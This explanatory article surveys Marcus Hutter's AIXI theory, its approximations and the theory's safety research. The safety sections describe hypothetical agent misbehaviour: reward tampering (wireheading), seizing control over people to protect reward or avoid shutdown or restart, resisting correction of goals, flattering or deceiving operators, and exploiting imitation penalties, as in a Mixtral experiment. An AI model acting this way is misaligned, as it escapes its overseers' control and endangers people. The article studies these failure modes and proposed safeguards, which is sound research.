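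The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. A new universal mixture then gives ν a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. The new mixture is as legitimate as the old one, because every computable environment still has positive weight.

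Following π produces no evidence against ν, since ν and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions on that path. The agent's belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is 99 per cent, so a deviation is worth at most 0.0099, even if it would lead to the maximum reward in every environment other than ν. If π is to do nothing and the agent expects 0.02 from it, the agent will keep following π.

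A dogmatic AIXI can do very badly even on easy tasks. If π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, for an average reward of 1/3, the agent will keep following π, although random guessing would earn 1/2. An agent with a horizon of one step avoids this problem because it ignores any punishment after that step.

A small change of machine is enough to produce this behaviour. For ε = 0.01, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the good one. For the good machine to imitate the bad one, it needs roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe the good machine, π and ε. Requiring short interpreters, as Hutter does to exclude unnatural machines in prediction, would therefore probably not exclude this one if π is simple. Showing the agent an encyclopedia first would not help either, because ν predicts the encyclopedia as well as the ordinary mixture does.

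A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. The machine uses the first *m* bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so the percepts, averaged over all programs, don't depend on what the agent does. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than *m* bits and the result fails if the agent lives longer than *m* steps.

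These results undermine the Legg-Hutter measure as an objective scale. For any machine used to measure intelligence, an AIXI built on some other machine scores close to the minimum. There is also a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also showed that Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI, is trivial because every policy has it in the class of all computable environments, even one that acts at random. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. A simple computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the same action as π and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

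"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM" (universal Turing machine). One remedy is an agent called BayesExp, which deliberately explores from time to time. Its average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal Turing machine it uses. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again.

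These remedies have a serious drawback. An agent can satisfy the optimality criterion by falling into a trap, because once it can't escape, even the best policy earns almost nothing and the agent does about as well. BayesExp must also take exploratory actions that it predicts will very likely reduce its reward or be dangerous. It seems doubtful that anyone would prefer such an agent to an AIXI with a sensible prior.

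In his slides, Hutter accepts that the real world has traps and calls for more exploratory policies and weaker optimality criteria. The 2024 textbook still centres on AIXI but also presents other universal agents. This broadens the theory but leaves open which universal Turing machine to use.

### Does the theory leave only computational questions?

In the abstract of his 2025 lectures, posted by the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, Hutter says the theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". The course slides contain almost the same claim.

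There is a good case for a weaker claim, that the formula leaves nothing else to decide once someone has fixed the universal Turing machine, the horizon and the source of reward. The program weights determine how the agent generalises, the full history serves as its memory, and expectimax handles planning and exploration. Hutter's example of encryption shows how much of the difficulty this leaves to computation. To AIXI, an encrypted observation is hardly more complex than a plain one, because a short program converts between them, but any agent with limited time would struggle to decrypt it.

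But computation can't settle the choices that remain. The 2015 results show that the choice of machine can matter forever. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. An agent with an infinite horizon and no discounting may put off earning rewards indefinitely, since it loses nothing by waiting. Rewards have to come from outside the theory, either from a human trainer or from a built-in task. The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment. Leike and Hutter end by asking what a good criterion of optimality would be, which is a conceptual question. The theory has reduced AI's conceptual problems to a short list, which is an achievement, but less than what is claimed in the abstract.

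### Approximating AIXI

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers policies of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It follows the policy with the highest provable lower bound on its value. Each cycle takes time on the order of 2^*l* · *t*, so even 100-bit policies are infeasible. A bad prior can also disable AIXItl. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, constructs a "Gödel prior" that stops it from acting at all.

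*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. It replaces each half of AIXI's formula with a method that needs less computation. ANU students build a scaled-down agent based on it.

For learning, it replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history. Each leaf of a tree represents one pattern of recent bits and counts the zeros and ones that have followed it. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, the leaf assigns a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being a one, which is 7/8 after three ones and no zeros. The number of trees is astronomical, but context tree weighting calculates their exact weighted average, with more weight on smaller trees, in time proportional to the maximum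 depth, which was 32 to 96 bits in the experiments.

For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of examining all of them:

1. Starting from the present, it moves down a search tree, favouring actions that have high estimated value or that it has rarely tried, and draws each percept from its learned model.
2. On reaching a new point in the tree, it adds that point and plays random actions up to the horizon.
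3. It uses the total reward to update the average for every point it passed.
4. After hundreds or thousands of such simulations, it takes the action with the highest average, observes the real percept and updates its model.

With unlimited simulations, these averages converge to the expectimax values for the model. In practice the agent could look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for the reward gained by exploring to outweigh the reward given up, unlike with the two arms. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random some of the time while it was learning.

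The same program learned eight small tasks without being told their rules. The table gives the resources it needed to play optimally or nearly optimally.

| Task | What the agent must learn | Cycles of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | To find the rewarding cell although all cells look alike | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | To find cheese in a maze where some cells look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
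| Tiger | To listen before choosing between two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but also to stand up before opening a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | To find one corner although all cells look alike | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | To beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | To exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
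| Kuhn poker | To play a three-card game against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The Tiger problem shows why an agent can do better by gathering information before it acts. Opening one door reveals gold and gives a reward of 10, while opening the other reveals a tiger and gives −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. After the agent listens once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second report agrees with the first, the door is safe with a probability of about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening it rises to about +6.7.

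MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general learning programs on all the tasks where Veness and colleagues could compare them. Replacing its search tree with a simpler planner that averaged random futures after each possible action made little difference, except on Extended Tiger, where the simpler planner lost 0.97 per cycle while the full agent gained 3.97.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that results like these had finally muted the criticism that the theory was only a theory. They showed that a working agent could be built from AIXI's design. But three-card poker took five million cycles, and Veness and colleagues acknowledged that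 their agent could not realistically handle real images or sound.

In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, which avoids AIXI's search through future plans. It keeps a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and uses the policies to predict its own future behaviour. It estimates the reward it would earn by taking each available action and then behaving as predicted, and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method that improves its value estimates step by step from experience.

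The original proof that Self-AIXI reaches optimal behaviour relies on unjustified assumptions, as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) notes, following an observation by Cole Wyeth. Here too the solution is more exploration. The paper makes the agent take a random action with a small probability ε, and its performance then comes close to optimal in the long run without those assumptions.

### When the environment contains other agents

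AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not computable. When two AIXIs interact, each is therefore outside the other's set of hypotheses, and Hutter's slides list this as a case without guarantees.

Game theorists call a more general form of this the grain-of-truth problem, after a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The difficulty is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The computable strategies don't qualify, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is generally incomputable.

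*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A player could normally defeat any prediction of its own action by asking for the prediction and doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases. The resulting set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for all reasonable beliefs about the set.

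If the players know the rules of a repeated game, Bayesian players in this set converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy. If they don't, the proof requires Thompson sampling, because purely Bayesian players may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues also correct a 2016 version of the work, which had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They also use the oracle to give a self-predicting agent like Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

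The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but it can't determine when a guess is close. They are far more tractable than an arbitrary incomputable strategy, but a player with a fixed time limit still couldn't use them.

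## What do the lectures say about the safety of superintelligent agents?

Hutter's November 2024 keynote, "ASI Safety via AIXI", starts from the premise that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe or unsafe without first defining one. AIXI has an exact definition, and Hutter says it may still be the only model of superintelligence that researchers can study rigorously. He sets aside the political and economic risks of AI and asks only how an agent would behave if it were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

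The premise is sound, but a proof about AIXI applies to a real machine only to the extent that the machine resembles AIXI. AIXI itself is also unsafe, so most of the safety theorems are about modified versions of it.

### Why AIXI would tamper with its reward

AIXI's formula adds up rewards but contains nothing about the task those rewards were meant to measure. Suppose an AIXI that plays chess finds a way to write to the memory cell where its computer stores the reward. It can then give itself the maximum reward at every step and has no more reason to play. This is called wireheading. A more capable planner is more likely to find such a shortcut. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares wireheading to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

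Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that learns its goal from reward signals cannot learn what its operators wanted the reward to represent. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the operators, and no observation can refute this.

A capable agent would also have a reason to test whether its reward is simply whatever number reaches its sensor. Suppose it considers this as likely as the alternative, that the reward depends on the task. The task gives a reward of 0.9 a step, 100 steps remain, and the agent can undo any tampering. If it keeps to the task, it gets 90. If it tampers for one step and finds that only the sensor matters, it keeps tampering and gets 1 a step, or 100 in total. If it finds that the reward depends on the task, it loses one step's reward, returns to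 the task and gets 89.1. The average of the two outcomes is 94.55, which is more than 90, so the agent tampers for the same reason that the agent with the two-armed machine tried the uncertain arm.

In the keynote, Hutter conjectures that a wireheading agent would still protect itself and gather resources, so it may not be harmless even if, like an addict, it has no other interests. He invites doctoral students to prove or disprove this. Arithmetic supports the conjecture, at least for an agent with a long horizon. If the agent already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step but faces a 1 per cent chance at each step that someone will switch it off, it can expect a total reward of about 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises this to about 1,000.

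The 2022 paper similarly concludes that an agent would need extensive control over anything that threatens it, including people, to make maximal long-term reward almost certain. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's available actions make such control possible. In an article carried by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

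The simplest remedy in the keynote is to add randomness so that the agent doesn't push its reward to the extreme. The others involve redesigning the agent.

### Agents that assume the worst

Exploration can also be dangerous, since an agent may fall into a trap while trying something new. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore presents an agent that avoids novelty. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across these models.

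Such an agent would explore very little, so it has a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates how much reward the mentor would get. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

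The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as some kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause *E*, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *w*(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The proof uses the kind of belief that could paralyse AIXI under the dogmatic prior, but as a safeguard. Let μ_E be an environment that behaves exactly like μ until *E* happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No evidence before *E* can distinguish the two, so the weight of μ_E stays at a fixed fraction *c*_E of the weight of μ. If β is high enough for the agent to keep μ_E on its list, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

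If *w*(μ) is 0.1 and *c*_E is 0.001, reducing the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.999999. A realistic environment would start with a far smaller weight, so Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act for a long time, until the evidence has raised that weight.

The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even be able to recognise it, which is a major strength. But they must trust the mentor not to cause it. The agent's set of models must contain both μ and μ_E, and true rewards must always exceed a positive minimum. The theorem also covers good events, so the same caution could stop the agent from being the first to do something useful. The agent can run only with a very simple set of models.

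A pessimistic agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor either. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives ½, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half of the time, however high the pessimism parameter β is. An observer could eventually tell the agent from the mentor.

### Agents with short episodes

The keynote's next remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

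The agent maximises only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has already received all of that reward, so power over the outside world is useless to it, even if it knows how to get it. The operator could still ask for something valuable, such as a plan for cancer research, and carry the answer out.

A human mentor chooses the actions for some whole episodes, with probability proportional to how much the agent expects to learn. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. The agent's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results assume that the agent gives positive probability to the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

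This alone does not establish safety, because an agent with a wrong model might believe that events outside the room affect its current reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore specify which world-models the agent considers and how it weighs them. With a further assumption, they prove that the agent is probably unambitious in the limit, but this does not guarantee safety in the early episodes. The room must also actually be sealed, and the agent still has a motive to flatter or deceive the operator, who sets the reward inside the room.

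### Agents that keep their goals

An agent that can access its own code could change its goal instead of its reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent that submits its moves as text. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns 1.

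The agent uses the command if it scores the future with the new utility function, because it then expects a perfect score at every step. If it scores the future with its current function, it refuses, because it predicts that its successor would no longer try to win at chess. An agent that ignores how a change would affect its later behaviour lacks this reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges them by its current utility function.

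Their main theorem is that every optimal policy in effect leaves such an agent's goals unchanged, even if the agent could make any change at any time. Earlier work by Bill Hibbard showed only that one such policy exists. The designers don't have to punish self-modification, so the agent remains free to make useful changes, such as speeding up its own code. The proof assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the environment nor its utility functions depend directly on the modifications.

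This remedy doesn't prevent wireheading. If the agent's current goal is to maximise the reward signal, it will keep that goal and may still take control of the signal. An agent that protects its goals would also have a reason to resist when its designers try to correct a mistake in those goals.

### Agents that prefer to stop

One of Hutter's safety proposals is to give a superintelligent agent a reason to shut itself down. The idea comes from the fact that AIXI's probabilities for what comes next, like those of Solomonoff induction, can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions.

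"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent values death exactly as it would value a state with a reward of 0 forever. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but here it can, because the value of death stays at 0 while the value of living changes. For example, an agent that could either live for ten more steps at a reward of 0.7 each or die now would choose to live, since living gives a total reward of 7. Subtracting 1 from every reward would lower that total to −3, so the agent would choose to die.

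| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 0 | Live |
| All lowered by 1 | 10 × (−0.3) = −3 | 0 | Die |
| All lowered by 1, with death also set to −1 per step | −3 | −10 | Live |

If rewards can't be negative and some other action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment provably avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent provably takes such an action when one is available.

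AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, which can't include its own death. Suppose it gives equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous environment has fallen to about 11 per cent, because the chance of surviving that long there is only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the path it actually follows, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it never jumps. The suicide theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to AIXI, which would first need a correct belief about which actions are fatal.

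Negative rewards could serve as a safety measure. The agent would do its task while it was too weak to find a way to destroy itself, then self-destruct once it became capable enough to be dangerous. Engineers wouldn't have to write down a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around. But Martin and colleagues warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct is a hard design problem.

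In the forum thread *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter’s ASI Safety via suicide?*, a commenter who had not watched the whole talk objected that the agent might overpower humans so that they couldn't force it to keep existing. A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose the agent above expects −3 from living on, and its operators would restart it half of the time, immediately and for all ten steps. Stopping is then worth −1.5. If seizing control takes four steps and guarantees a permanent end, it is worth −1.2, so the agent seizes control. If the restart probability is 20 per cent, stopping is worth −0.6, so the agent just stops. The scheme therefore requires operators who can convincingly promise to leave the machine off, but they would be under pressure to restart a valuable system.

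The commenter also doubted that such an agent could compete with commercial systems, and pointed out that restraint by one developer doesn't stop another from building something dangerous. Nobody in the thread gave a substantive answer. The essay *the aixi perspective on ai safety* partly defends the scheme on the grounds that it relies only on provable general properties of the agent's predictor, so nobody has to read the agent's beliefs. But this doesn't answer the point about competition, because the agent stops working when it becomes superhuman, and developers who want superhuman work would have to give up that work to use it.

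### Why imitating humans is not enough

A more familiar safeguard is to let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for straying from human behaviour. Developers do this with language models, which they first train to imitate human text and then train on rewards, with a penalty for departing from the original imitator. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which is the expected amount of evidence the agent's actions give an observer that they came from the agent and not the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which Hutter co-wrote, proves that this safeguard can fail when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor.

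The proof again relies on hypotheses that agree until some new event. For every model of the human, another behaves identically until the event and then maximises reward. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and observing more human behaviour before the event can't reduce that share. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximising reward for a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues and even if the humans never behaved that way.

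More training data helps very little, because the agent needs an event that is simple to describe and has not happened before, and such events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and a separate program set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were. With a total KL budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) for each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text), the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern in which both sides said nothing. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and continuing the silence used almost none of the budget. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model's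 teacher above this one 88.7 per cent of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent still moved towards silence, but less completely. That budget allows behaviour the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent can, within a small budget, push an imitator into simple behaviour that no human would show. It doesn't test the claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple in general, and the silence it produced was a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

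Their proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the human gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent with any finite KL budget can't take it. The imitator's probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, which the design can make very likely, an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the human. No one has yet found a practical way to compute the imitator, and the agent may fall well short of the best superhuman performance.

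### An agent outside its world

AIXI's main limitation as a model of a real machine is that it is not part of the world it acts on. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their mind. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. But a real computer's calculations are physical events, so the agent's actions could damage or change them. The 2016 work on self-modification had to add this possibility explicitly, as a special kind of action.

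The most direct fix is to use Solomonoff's distribution to predict actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail at a trivial task, in which the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule easily. But for some incomputable sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the rule, even though each reward repeats the action just before it.

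That result is limited because an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, and nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether this works when the environment involves chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Wyeth and Hutter meant joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, not as a good solution.

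Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, the device that also solves the grain-of-truth problem. Its environments can consult the oracle too, so the agent is no harder to compute than the things it predicts and can treat its own actions as part of the world. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. In a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

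Vanessa Kosoy, who spoke in the same Sydney programme as Wyeth and Hutter, took the criticism further in an abstract posted by the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute. She objects that theories like AIXI base an agent's beliefs and goals on its own actions and percepts, whereas alignment requires goals about objective reality. This also explains why wireheading is so hard to remove from AIXI, whose goal refers only to the reward it receives.

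Commenters on *the aixi perspective on ai safety* raise the different problem that a trained neural network may end up pursuing something other than the reward its designers specify, whereas AIXI pursues exactly that reward. The essay's author replies that a bad prior can make AIXI persistently wrong about where its rewards come from, which might look much the same from outside. He also expects, though he is unsure, that training on longer tasks will make systems seek reward more directly. Results about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all, so he hopes to transfer control methods that tolerate errors and is sceptical of specifying human values directly.
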